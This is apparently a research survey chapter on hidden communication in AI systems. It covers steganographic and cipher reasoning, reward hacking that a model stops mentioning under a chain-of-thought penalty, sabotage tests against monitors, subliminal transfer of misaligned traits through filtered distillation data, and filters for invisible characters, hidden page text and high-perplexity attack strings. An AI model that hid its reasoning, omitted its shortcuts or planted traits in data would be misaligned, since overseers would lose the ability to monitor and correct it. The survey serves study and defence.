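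In that run, the researchers rewarded every correct intermediate value, which ordinary training would not do. They then rewarded only the final result. The small Qwen model stayed at chance, but Qwen3.5-397B, a model about ten times its size, reached 100 per cent within 30 training steps. It learned to keep an accurate hidden record although nothing rewarded the record itself. The researchers had described the hiding method to the model, so it did not have to invent one.

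A correct record doesn't prove that a model used it, because the model could have worked everything out internally and written the values down afterwards. To check, Schulz and colleagues changed one value in the records of the models that had succeeded and let the models continue. Beyond the first three or four positions, no model returned to the true values. Some carried the error forward, and others produced values that fitted neither version. This is fairly good evidence that the models depended on what they had written, but it isn't conclusive, because models may behave unusually when a record contains a mistake they didn't make.

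The researchers propose that steganographic reasoning demands too much of a single pass. The model has to recover the last value, compute the next, hide it and continue a sensible answer. Messaging, encoded reasoning and the packing task each leave out part of this work. In the packing task, picking an arbitrary combination requires no reasoning. The researchers did not design the experiments to test this explanation, but it fits the results.

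If it is right, software agents deserve more suspicion than chatbots, because much of an agent's work consists of choices that hardly matter, such as what to name a variable. Schulz and colleagues recommend that monitors pay special attention to these choices. The failures are more reassuring because the hidden computations were much simpler than anything a scheming model would need. However, the researchers could afford to train only small and medium-sized models, and gave the strongest ones instructions without training. The models that succeeded on the packing task were the more capable ones, so the failures of smaller models on other tasks are weak evidence of what a leading developer's training could produce.

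### Worse than a row of dots

In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) reached a similar result with a different test. Karpov gave five Claude and GPT models arithmetic problems, equations and mazes to solve in secret while they answered an unrelated question. Karpov set the difficulty separately for each model and kept only problems that the model could solve with plain written reasoning but not without it. Each of the 18 combinations of model and problem type had 50 problems.

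A model succeeded only if it solved the hidden problem without alerting the monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and failed the same problem both when answering immediately and when answering after writing 400 full stops. The full stops carry no intermediate results, but they give the model more passes in which to compute. No combination had a success rate above 11 per cent, and most had a rate of zero.

After writing full stops, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems that it did not solve covertly, and there were no problems that it solved only covertly. GPT-5.4-mini solved 14 problems only after writing full stops and 11 only covertly, which is too close to show a difference. Some models did well when they only had to hide numbers that Karpov supplied, and Claude Opus 4.5 hid eight single digits without error. The difficulty again lay in solving a problem and hiding the numbers at the same time.

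The evidence does not fully support Karpov's conclusion that developers do not yet need to monitor agents for steganographic reasoning that a prompt can produce. The visible questions asked for advice or opinions, where almost every word has to contribute to the answer. GPT-5.5 managed to reason steganographically from a prompt alone when the visible task was better suited to it.

Models also have a limited ability to reason in openly unreadable text. Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025), in *All Code, No Thought*, prompted and fine-tuned up to ten models to reason in 28 ciphers and tested them on mathematics problems. Leading models reasoned accurately in Rot13, the letter-shifting cipher that Anwar and colleagues used, but struggled to reason in less familiar ciphers, often even when they could translate them into English. Models did better with ciphers that are common in training data.

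The models that Schulz and colleagues trained learned encoded reasoning quickly in September 2026, but they only had to record one of a few values at each step. Solving a mathematics problem in cipher means writing whole sentences and equations in it. A private language in which to plan is much harder than a short private notation, which many models could probably learn.

### Strange words and self-control

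Drifted wording has already appeared in a model that people use. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) includes passages from the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 in which words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" keep recurring where their ordinary meanings don't fit. This could be harmless, as Anwar and colleagues said of a similar passage.

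Reinforcement learning could produce such words even without pressure on the model to conceal its reasoning. If the training software scores only the answer, nothing keeps words in the reasoning close to their usual meanings, and habits that don't harm the answer can persist. The odd words may be padding, like many of the tokens in the nonsense prompts that Rakotonirina and colleagues analysed, or the model may have come to rely on them. To find out, a researcher could delete a word or replace it with a plain synonym, then let the model continue. If the answers stay the same, the model probably didn't rely on that word.

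To reason steganographically on purpose, a model would have to control what goes into its chain of thought. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability and found it generally weak. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that it scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark for this ability. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

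AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. As 凤凰网 reports, recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty keeping it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. Long tasks therefore help overseers, because the model has to write out more steps and has more chances to include what it was told to leave out. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out without being told to.

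Sabotage tests suggest how much this control helps a model avoid detection. In SHADE-Arena, a monitor watches a model that does an assigned job while secretly pursuing a second task. *Section 4b* reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 4 to 5 per cent of the time, the highest rate of any model tested, and attributes this to the model's keeping the second task out of its reasoning. In another test, Minimal-LinuxBench, the model succeeded 11.4 per cent of the time when the monitor could not read its reasoning and 2.7 per cent when it could. So the model's reasoning still exposed most of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

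### Anthropic's paraphrase test

Researchers can also look for a code without knowing what it is. If a model's reasoning depends on exact wording, paraphrasing it should remove useful information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, describes a test based on this principle.

According to *Section 4b*, Anthropic paraphrased the model's reasoning on mathematics tasks, then retrained on the original and paraphrased versions and measured the share of problems solved at the first attempt. Both scores were between 0.864 and 0.866, compared with 0.163 after retraining with the reasoning left blank.

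The low score is needed to interpret the two high ones. If the model had scored nearly as well with blank reasoning, paraphrasing would have had little effect either way, and the test could not have detected a code. But the reasoning improved the score a great deal, and nearly all of that improvement remained after paraphrasing. A person who reads the model's working on a mathematics problem is therefore probably seeing most of what makes it useful.

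"Most" leaves some room. Suppose the model used a code on a small share of the problems, s, and that paraphrasing those solutions was as damaging as deleting them. The average score would fall by

(0.864 − 0.163) × s ≈ 0.7 × s

A code used on about one in 350 problems would lower the score by 0.002, as much as the entire gap between the reported scores. The test could not distinguish a code that rare from ordinary variation.

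A code unrelated to mathematics would be even harder to find. If the model used its working on an equation to keep track of whether it was being watched, a paraphrase could erase that record without changing the mathematics score. The test measures only what helps solve the problems, so it suits encoded reasoning about the task but not steganographic reasoning, which is by definition about something else.

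A code can also survive paraphrasing, as the one in Dineen and colleagues' summaries partly did. A model has little reason to hide anything when it does mathematics, so the result may not carry over to tasks where the model's aims conflict with its overseer's.

### Google's accidental penalty

The paraphrase test cannot detect reasoning that a model leaves unwritten, and the clearest recent account of a problem with written reasoning involves such an omission. It concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut, such as satisfying the grading program without doing the task. Models often write down their plans to do this. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that GPT-4o caught far more reward hacking in programming tasks when it could read another model's chain of thought than when it saw only actions and outputs.

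Penalising a model for writing such plans may teach it to obscure them. When OpenAI trained a model against a monitor of its reasoning, the model learned to obscure what the monitor penalised, according to Schulz and colleagues' summary. Google later did something similar by mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

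Cheng quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small training run that did not contribute to any model Google released, so they do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

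Putting these together shows what happened more clearly. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Mentioned | 89 | 80 |

Shortcuts that the model did not mention in its reasoning roughly quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only about a tenth. Its use of suspicious words fell by 61 per cent, far more than the mentioned shortcuts did. An overseer who counted those words would have thought the training was working, even though the model was taking more shortcuts than before. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

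This is a case of omission because nothing indicates that the missing plans were in the text in another form. The model had no need to put them there. When the run began, it was already taking some shortcuts without writing about them, so it could evidently plan them internally. Leaving the plans out also avoided the penalty as well as disguising them would have, and omitting a sentence is much easier than learning a code.

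The fall in vocabulary would not be enough to show that the model was using a code, because it could also have switched to words that the count did not include. Schulz and colleagues cite an experiment in which models under pressure from a word filter learned to avoid the forbidden words while their reasoning stayed readable. Anwar and colleagues' comparison of readers could distinguish these possibilities. A researcher would give a second copy of the model the solutions with and without the reasoning, and ask it which ones contained shortcuts. If the reasoning did not help the copy at all, there would be no sign of a code in it.

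Google sees the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy avoids training a model to leave things out, but it cannot ensure that the reasoning is complete. Even at the start of the run, the model's reasoning omitted about one in nine of the shortcuts it took.

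## Training data that carries a trait without mentioning it

In distillation, developers train a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model, often after filtering out anything they don't want the student to learn. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can acquire a trait of its teacher from data that never mentions the trait. *Nature* published a version of the study in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

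### Owls from numbers

In the main experiment, the researchers used a system prompt to tell a GPT-4.1 model from OpenAI, the teacher, that it loved owls. They then gave the teacher short sequences of numbers to continue. A program discarded every reply that broke a strict format, so no words got through. They fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of the same model without the prompt, on the remaining numbers and asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was.

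According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models trained on numbers from a teacher model with a favourite animal or tree named that favourite more than 60 per cent of the time. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, named it 12 per cent of the time. The control accounts for the possibility that fine-tuning on numbers could by itself change which animal a model names. Teachers that wrote computer code instead of numbers also passed on their preferences.

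Teachers with worse traits also passed them on. One teacher had been trained on insecure code and had become misaligned, giving harmful answers to ordinary questions. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output, but the student still became misaligned. The same thing happened when the teacher wrote out reasoning for mathematics problems and the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and harmless. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) later ran a replication with number sequences in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*. A student based on the open model Qwen2.5-7B gave no misaligned answers before training and gave them 29.5 per cent of the time afterwards. A student based on Llama 3.1 gave them only 0.6 per cent of the time after training.

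Cloud and colleagues searched the data for the trait by hand and with models acting as classifiers. They also put examples in a model's context window instead of training the model on them. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

### Paraphrases that contradict the trait

Sentences give a reader more to check than numbers do, but they can carry a trait too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrase sentences about subjects such as microscopes and software updates. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1. A student model trained on 10,000 of these named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a student of a neutral teacher did.

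The teacher then paraphrased sentences attacking dolphins, including one that called them vicious bullies. The preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. The preference for eagles rose by 11.1 points with unrelated sentences and 12.8 with hostile ones. Paraphrases of the hostile sentences by a neutral teacher made no significant difference, so the frequent mentions of the animals don't explain the result.

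The effect was much weaker for other animals. Wolves and elephants gained less than three points each, and the gain for owls was not statistically significant. Gisler and colleagues tested hostile sentences only with the two animals that had shown strong effects, and the paraphrases had no systematic human check. Still, a reviewer who read the training data would have expected it, if anything, to reduce the student's preference for dolphins.

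### Why the base model matters

Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano did not pass its preference to a student based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, and Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern even when they picked the 10,000 sequences that looked most likely to affect each student. Numbers from a malicious Qwen teacher made 45 per cent of a Qwen student's answers misaligned, but less than 1 per cent of a Llama or Gemma student's.

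A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps explain this. If the teacher and student started from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step towards imitating the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

An invented model with two weights, a and b, shows how. Both weights start at 0. The model's answer to a number task is a + b, and its liking for owls is b. Someone changes the teacher so that b = 1, which makes its number answer 1 and its liking for owls 1. The student trains only on the number answer. Its own answer is too low, and raising either weight would help equally, so a small step raises both:

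(0, 0) → (0.1, 0.1)

Training only on numbers has given the student a slight preference for owls. In a model with a different starting point, the number answer might be a − b. The same training would then raise a and lower b, which would reduce the student's preference for owls.

"Towards the teacher" has a precise meaning here. Multiply the student's change in each weight by the teacher's change in that weight, then add the results. The total can't be negative:

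0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

This holds for all the weights together, but not necessarily for a particular trait. If the teacher had a = 2 and b = −1, its number answer would still be 1 and the student would take the same step. The total would still be positive (0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1), but the student would come to like owls while the teacher disliked them. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) found that for some animals, the preference did not transfer to real students or even fell.

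Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The student learned to recognise digits without training on any pictures of digits or on the outputs that stand for digits. The theorem fits this case better than it fits the owl experiment, where the teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its system prompt.

With richer text, a trait may pass between models that don't share a base. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, used Logit-Linear Selection, which selects existing text instead of generating it. They started with 740,000 pairs of better and worse answers and kept the 25,000 that best matched the preferences of a model told to flatter its users. The selected pairs look unrelated to flattery, but training on them made five models more sycophantic.

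### What the student picks up

Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation based on linked tokens, which *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) summarises. A model computes the scores of all the tokens in its vocabulary from a much shorter list of numbers, so it can't always raise one score without changing others. For example, raising the probability of "owl" might also raise that of "087". A teacher that loved owls would then write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to write "087" would also become more likely to say "owl".

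Schrodi and colleagues later found that the preference still transferred when students trained only on tokens without such links. They traced most of the effect to divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different favourites would write different tokens. Excluding those positions from training mostly removed the effect. This shows where the signal is in the data, but not how learning to write a different digit could change a model's favourite animal.

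Blank and colleagues attribute the transfer to a shift along one internal direction. They calculated the shift using the method Ball and colleagues used for the refusal direction, comparing the model's average internal states with the animal prompt and with a neutral one. Adding this shift to an unprompted model produced numbers that passed on the preference. Removing the shift from a prompted teacher as it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Training gave the student a similar shift, and undoing it removed more than half of the student's preference. For four of the 16 animals tested, adding the shift did not make a model favour the animal, and as this explanation predicts, none of those four preferences transferred.

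Hadley and Gultepe partly disagree in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). They found a single clear shift in students whose teachers had received one directly, but not in students of prompted teachers. They measured the shift differently, comparing the student with a direction derived from requests for information about each animal, which may explain some of the disagreement. But they also failed to learn a usable shift from a prompted teacher's numbers. The best-supported view is that a shift explains much of the effect in some models, and that the student learns it at divergence tokens.

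Each example carries only a weak signal. Suppose a fondness for owls raises the probability of a certain number from 1 to 1.2 per cent. In 10,000 draws, the number would appear about 120 times instead of 100, while chance alone typically moves the count by about 10. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities would pick up the difference immediately. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, using teachers with a known internal shift. Students trained on the full probabilities recovered the shift almost exactly from a few hundred sequences, while those trained on only the chosen numbers did much worse even with tens of thousands.

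### A fragile effect

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common shortcut in fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while a rank-8 addition has 2 × 8 × 4,000 = 64,000.

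In Nief and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the original model named wolves in 8.9 per cent of answers. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model, the figure was 1 per cent at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 22 per cent at rank 256. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. When the researchers removed the system prompt used in training, the rank-32 figure fell to 12.9 per cent.

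These results don't show that the effect is harmless. LoRA is popular because it takes little compute, and a deployed model may well use the system prompt it was trained with. Cloud and colleagues got their strongest results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public, so outsiders can't check whether it uses LoRA.

A trait may also transfer weakly because of how the student is trained, even though the data carries the signal. Hu and colleagues recovered the teacher's preference from numbers that barely affected Llama students. The same numbers did change the students' preferences when the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the students' system prompt or trained only the embedding matrix.

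A student can also retain a trait without showing it. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*) trained three chains of ten students, each student on numbers from the one before. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6 per cent and the tenth in 21.1 per cent. Without their usual system prompt, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but their internal state was still shifted in the teachers' direction on every question. All three would therefore have passed a safety test that used the wrong system prompt. Other chains might lose the trait sooner, because the researchers chose two of the three teachers for having most of their replies pass the filter.

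### Finding or blocking the signal

Hu and colleagues search for the system prompt that produced the teacher's numbers. In theory, that prompt makes the numbers more probable, on average, than any other would. Their method, SALVE, first finds numerical input that acts as a system prompt and makes the data as probable as possible. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt in words, and keeps the sentences that fit the data best. One result described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". In the same test, the search that Zou and colleagues introduced for adversarial suffixes found only gibberish.

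SALVE examines the data before training, but a developer who has already trained a student can examine the change in its weights instead. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, matched that change to words and identified the trait of nearly every student they trained.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, remove a trait without knowing what it is. Their method, STIFLE, needs several datasets from one teacher, each on a different task. It assumes that the trait changes the student's weights by about the same amount every time, while useful skills vary. Suppose a skill contributes 2, 10 and 6 to three students, and the trait contributes 1, 1.1 and 0.9. The skill is much larger on average, but dividing each average by its variance reverses the order:

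skill: 6 ÷ 10.67 ≈ 0.56

trait: 1 ÷ 0.0067 ≈ 150

Amplifying the direction found this way made a student model mention its teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a developer would be able to identify the trait.

Other methods act during training. Liu and colleagues penalise the student only when it moves too far toward a specified trait. Yanagisawa and colleagues penalise any departure from the original model's probabilities, strongly at first and then gradually less. Their method worked better than applying the penalty late, and more consistently than paraphrasing the prompts in the data or freezing some of the model's layers.

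| Method | What the developer needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SALVE (Hu and colleagues) | The data and the base model | Named the animal in 18 of 20 runs; other methods managed 0 to 7 |
| STIFLE (Egan and colleagues) | Several datasets from one teacher | Removed animal preferences with almost no loss of skill |
| Penalty on a known trait (Liu and colleagues) | The name of the trait | Misaligned answers fell from 29.5 to 6.4 per cent, owl preference from 30.7 to 1.7 |
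| Early penalty on all change (Yanagisawa and colleagues) | The base model | Average rise in an animal's probability fell from 3.0 to 0.2 points with numbers, and from 3.32 to 0.85 with written reasoning |

Most of these tests used animal preferences in small open models. SALVE was less reliable when the teacher's trait came from an internal shift instead of a prompt, and faults in real models seldom come from one sentence in a system prompt. STIFLE returns a direction even when there is no trait to find, and Egan and colleagues did not test traits that appear only in certain situations. Penalizing a known trait does not help against one that nobody suspects. For now, a developer who knows which model produced the data may learn more by testing that model directly, as Gisler and colleagues suggest.

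### Is this meaning?

The numbers carry information about the teacher. The teacher's choice among acceptable numbers, like the prisoner Alice's choice between two wordings, depends slightly on something the reader can't see. The shared base model acts somewhat like the prisoners' key, since the same numbers have little effect on a student with a different base model.

This differs from sending a hidden message, where Alice chooses the message and Bob learns what it is. The teacher model that favoured owls was only continuing number sequences, and nobody had to intend for the student to favour owls. The student doesn't decode the numbers either. A model given the numbers in its context window could not reliably identify the trait. Training on them makes the student favour owls without teaching it that its teacher did.

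The training data also conveys a trait less exactly than a message would. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named cats 39 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8 per cent for the original model. The students had picked up the subject but mostly not the teacher's attitude towards it. The attitude made a large difference for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65 per cent of answers if their teacher loved it and 3 per cent if their teacher hated it.

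A trait can also turn into a related one. A teacher told to favour emerald raised a student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald". *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared 30 possible answers in each test. An answer other than the teacher's gained most in 75 per cent of cases, against the 97 per cent expected by chance, so the signal favours the teacher's trait, but imprecisely.

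The numbers might still have had a meaning that people overlooked. For example, a model that favors cats could write more nines because cats proverbially have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe reasoned that random changes to the weights would weaken such learned associations and so reduce the effect. When they made the same random changes to teacher and student, the effect instead became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This suggests that much of the effect comes from accidental connections in the shared weights, although real associations could still contribute.

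A student model that picks up a trait from such data is more like a child picking up an accent than a prisoner reading a coded letter. The parents may be talking about the weather, and neither they nor the child need notice that the accent is being passed on. But a child can pick up an accent from anyone, while a student trained on numbers usually picks up a trait only from a teacher with the same base model.

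Someone could use the effect deliberately by giving a teacher model a harmful trait and publishing numbers it generates. Unlike a hidden message, the numbers would contain nothing for the student to read. Rewording can damage a hidden message, but here it could make matters worse. In Gisler and colleagues' experiment, the original sentences were harmless, and the preference came from the model that reworded them.

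## How far two-audience text can be detected

People who read through the numbers that made a model favour owls could not find the preference in them, but anyone could detect it by training a suitable model on the same numbers and asking that model about animals. Whether such text can be detected depends on who is looking, what they have access to, whether they look before or after a model processes the text, and how many false alarms they can tolerate.

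A visitor to the Millbrook page can see what is on the screen and, with a little effort, read the stored file. The company that runs an assistant can also log every token the model receives. Examining the numbers a model computes as it works requires its weights, which usually only its developer has. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well people can tell, from its actions, its outputs and any other available evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. By that definition, the same system can be easy for its developer to monitor and hard for a customer. UK AISI adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that nobody understands their limits well.

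A check that runs before the model receives a text can stop the text from having any effect. A later check has more evidence, including what the model did, but by then an agent may have already acted on the text, for example by sending an email. For training data, a later check means paying for a training run first.

A detection rate means little without a false alarm rate, since a program that flagged every text would catch every hidden message. People who plant a mark themselves can sometimes limit false alarms in advance, as the ICML organisers did by drawing phrases at random. Li and colleagues do something similar with the invisible marks they put in documents to find out whether a model has trained on them. The author draws K candidate marks, publishes one of them at random and keeps the rest secret. Later, the author tests the model with all K and makes an accusation only if the published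 mark ranks among the top k. If the model never trained on the documents, the published mark is no likelier to rank highly than any other, so

chance of a false alarm ≤ k ÷ K

With 100 candidates and k = 1, the chance of a false positive is at most 1 per cent. Someone looking for text that other people have hidden has no such guarantee. They have to estimate the false-positive rate from samples without hidden text, and the texts they then check may be messier than those samples.

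### Inspecting the characters

Invisible characters are the easiest kind of two-audience text to detect, because a program only has to compare each code point with a list. The tag characters, for example, all lie between U+E0000 and U+E007F. The check finds every character on the list without any estimation and needs only the stored text, so a company can run it on every message before the model receives it and on every reply before the user does. But it is often left out, including from most procedures for cleaning training data.

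Removing tag characters takes more care than finding them. AWS warns that a single pass can fail in Java, which stores each tag character as two halves. Deleting one character can join stray halves on either side of it into a new one. The program AWS recommends repeats the pass until nothing changes and also deletes stray halves. Developers can instead use a filter that rejects the whole message instead of cleaning it, but AWS advises testing the filter on ordinary traffic first to see what else it blocks.

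Ordinary text contains invisible characters too. Stripping them turns a few flags plain black, makes letters in some Persian words run together, and splits some emoji into their parts. The woman astronaut emoji is a woman and a rocket linked by a zero-width joiner, and without the joiner the two appear separately.

A filter can avoid most of this damage by removing only the characters that are out of place, which is the test the Unicode Consortium's working group proposed for display. Such a filter is less certain to catch hidden text, because a character in a permitted place could still be part of a code. For most companies that risk is acceptable, since a long hidden instruction would need far more characters than ordinary text has permitted places for.

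### Comparing what is displayed with what is extracted

Text hidden by styling, layers or fonts consists of ordinary characters, so a list of code points doesn't help detect it. A checker can instead render the page, run text recognition on a screenshot, and compare the result with the text an extractor returns. On the Millbrook page, the sentence giving the winter price is the only one that appears in the extracted text but not in the screenshot. The comparison doesn't rely on a list of suspicious phrases, so it can catch a false price as readily as a command. It can also catch a font that draws an 8 for a 6, which a search for hidden elements would miss.

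However, most of the text that a page hides is harmless. The comparison also flags closed menus, answers that open with a click and labels for screen readers. Office files would produce even more false alarms, because most of the presentations that Li examined had speaker notes, and a checker that reported every difference would flag them all.

Text recognition makes mistakes of its own. Suppose the software misreads one character in 1,000. It would then make about three mistakes on a page of 3,000 characters, and the chance of its making none would be

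0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent

A checker that reported every difference would flag 95 per cent of legitimate pages for this reason alone, but if it ignored small differences it would miss a font that changes a single digit of a price.

The comparison also has to use the copy of the page that the model received, because a site may send agents a different copy than it sends people. It can still miss very faint text, because recognition software may read words that a person can't make out, and its output will then match the page's text.

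A company can avoid judging the differences by giving the model only the words in the screenshot. Most hidden text then never reaches the model, and nobody has to deal with alarms. But the assistant can no longer answer a question if the answer appears only after a click, and it loses image descriptions that might have helped the user.

### Measuring how surprising a text is

A string found by automated search is visible and may contain only ordinary characters, but it is very unlikely to occur in normal writing. Perplexity measures this. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, it is

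perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × sum of log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

The sum runs over all the tokens, and P is the probability a language model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Suppose the probabilities for a four-token phrase are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, whose fourth root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the phrase is as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Four tokens of noise might have probabilities of 1/1,000, 1/10,000, 1/100,000 and 1/10,000. Their product is 10⁻¹⁶, so the perplexity is 10,000.

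In *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, Rando and Vaiter (2026) measured the perplexity of 100-token strings that contain no readable request but still lead a model to begin a harmful answer. They tested versions of Llama 2, Gemma, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with about 7 billion weights each, and used 3,000 conversations with GPT-4 for comparison. On all four models, the strings had much higher perplexity than ordinary text of similar length, and the two sets of values were clearly separate. The difference was larger than earlier work had found for suffixes added to a readable request.

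These conditions favour a filter. Conversations with GPT-4 are mostly smooth prose, whereas real messages contain order numbers, code and unusual names, all of which raise perplexity. There was also no reason to make the strings look plausible during the search, but an attacker who expected a filter would have one.

Length causes a further difficulty. Put 20 tokens of the noise above into a document with 980 tokens of ordinary text, and the perplexity of the whole is

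exp((980 × log 4 + 20 × log 10,000) ÷ 1,000) ≈ 4.7

The ordinary text alone would score 4, so the noise barely changes the score. A filter that scores short stretches separately would find the noise easily, but it would make many more measurements per document and wrongly flag more order numbers.

Perplexity filters can't detect attacks written in fluent text. A prompt injection in plain English has the perplexity of plain English, and so do the irrelevant system prompts that made a model choose option A. Rando and Vaiter observe that readable structure makes attacks harder to spot. It doesn't necessarily make them weaker, since readable injections succeeded more often than noise in tests by Hofer and colleagues. A perplexity filter is still worth having because it takes little compute and removes one kind of attack.

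### Comparing what two readers can do with a text

A good cover text resembles other text, and the theorems about Alice and the warden show that no inspection of the wording can detect a perfect one. Looking for odd text can also raise false alarms, as Anwar and colleagues point out, because training can leave harmless oddities in a model's writing. They measure how useful a text is instead of how it looks. People and models hide information for a reader to act on, so the advantage should show in what that reader does.

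The measurement needs a task with known answers and two models. One, the receiver, can decode the text if there is anything to decode. The other, the sentinel, is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Each attempts the task with the text and without it:

gain = score with the text − score without it

steganographic gap = receiver's gain − sentinel's gain

Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap, the share of the text's usefulness that only the receiver can obtain:

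normalised gap = 1 − (sentinel's gain ÷ receiver's gain)

In the coin-flip experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained three versions of a model. One used no code words. A second used the Sun and Moon code, and a third could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails. The third model's reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points and the second model's by 37, so the normalised gap between them was

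1 − 37 ÷ 52 ≈ 0.29

When the sentinel was the model that used no code words, the gap was 0.92. The same model had a gap of 0.70 when it read the second model's reasoning, which contained two code words it didn't know. The second model also didn't know two of the code words in the third model's reasoning, but its gap was only 0.29. Counting unknown words would not have predicted this difference, presumably because a reader who already knows half of a code can guess much of the rest.

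The gap also grows as more of the text is encoded. Anwar and colleagues wrote the numbers in a model's reasoning as words, then scrambled a varying share of all the words with Rot13 before showing the reasoning to the sentinel. The receiver saw the original. When the same model played both roles, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words scrambled to 1 with all of them scrambled. With a smaller sentinel, the gap was negative when few words were scrambled, because the smaller model was worse at the problems and had more to gain from reading the reasoning.

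In a more realistic test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on up to 6,000 examples of reasoning in a substitution cipher. The model solved programming problems while adding a backdoor, code that does something different when it receives a secret input. Both readers then tried to find the secret input in the reasoning. More training on the cipher widened the gap. The gap was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5, perhaps because the GPT-4.1 sentinels were more similar in their habits to the model that wrote the text, or because the newer models' safeguards limited their performance.

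Dineen and colleagues' monitor missed the channel in their network game, but the same comparison would have exposed it. The copy of the receiver with no memory of earlier rounds was in effect a sentinel, and the experienced receiver got nearly all of the gain.

A result of zero is harder to interpret. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them, using data in which English applicants always failed and Welsh applicants always succeeded. Training penalised any mention of nationality, but the model learned to use a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants. Its decisions matched the biased data about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for decisions made by comparing income with expenses. An untrained copy predicted the decisions from the summaries as accurately as the trained model did, so there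 was no positive gap. Anwar and colleagues describe the tone as an open signal that any capable model can read.

The summary reveals the decision but not the reason for it. Neither model could work out an applicant's nationality from the summary, and a loan officer who read one might expect a refusal but couldn't tell that nationality was the reason. Comparing two models also can't establish what people would notice. Using human readers in the sentinel's role would come closer to answering the question an overseer cares about, though paying people to attempt the same task many times would be expensive.

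Anwar and colleagues also used the measure to train a small model to paraphrase coded reasoning. They rewarded it for narrowing the gap without changing the receiver's answers, and it nearly closed the gap by making the reasoning more useful to the sentinel. Whereas Anthropic's paraphrase test checks for damage to the reasoning, this paraphraser works more like a translator.

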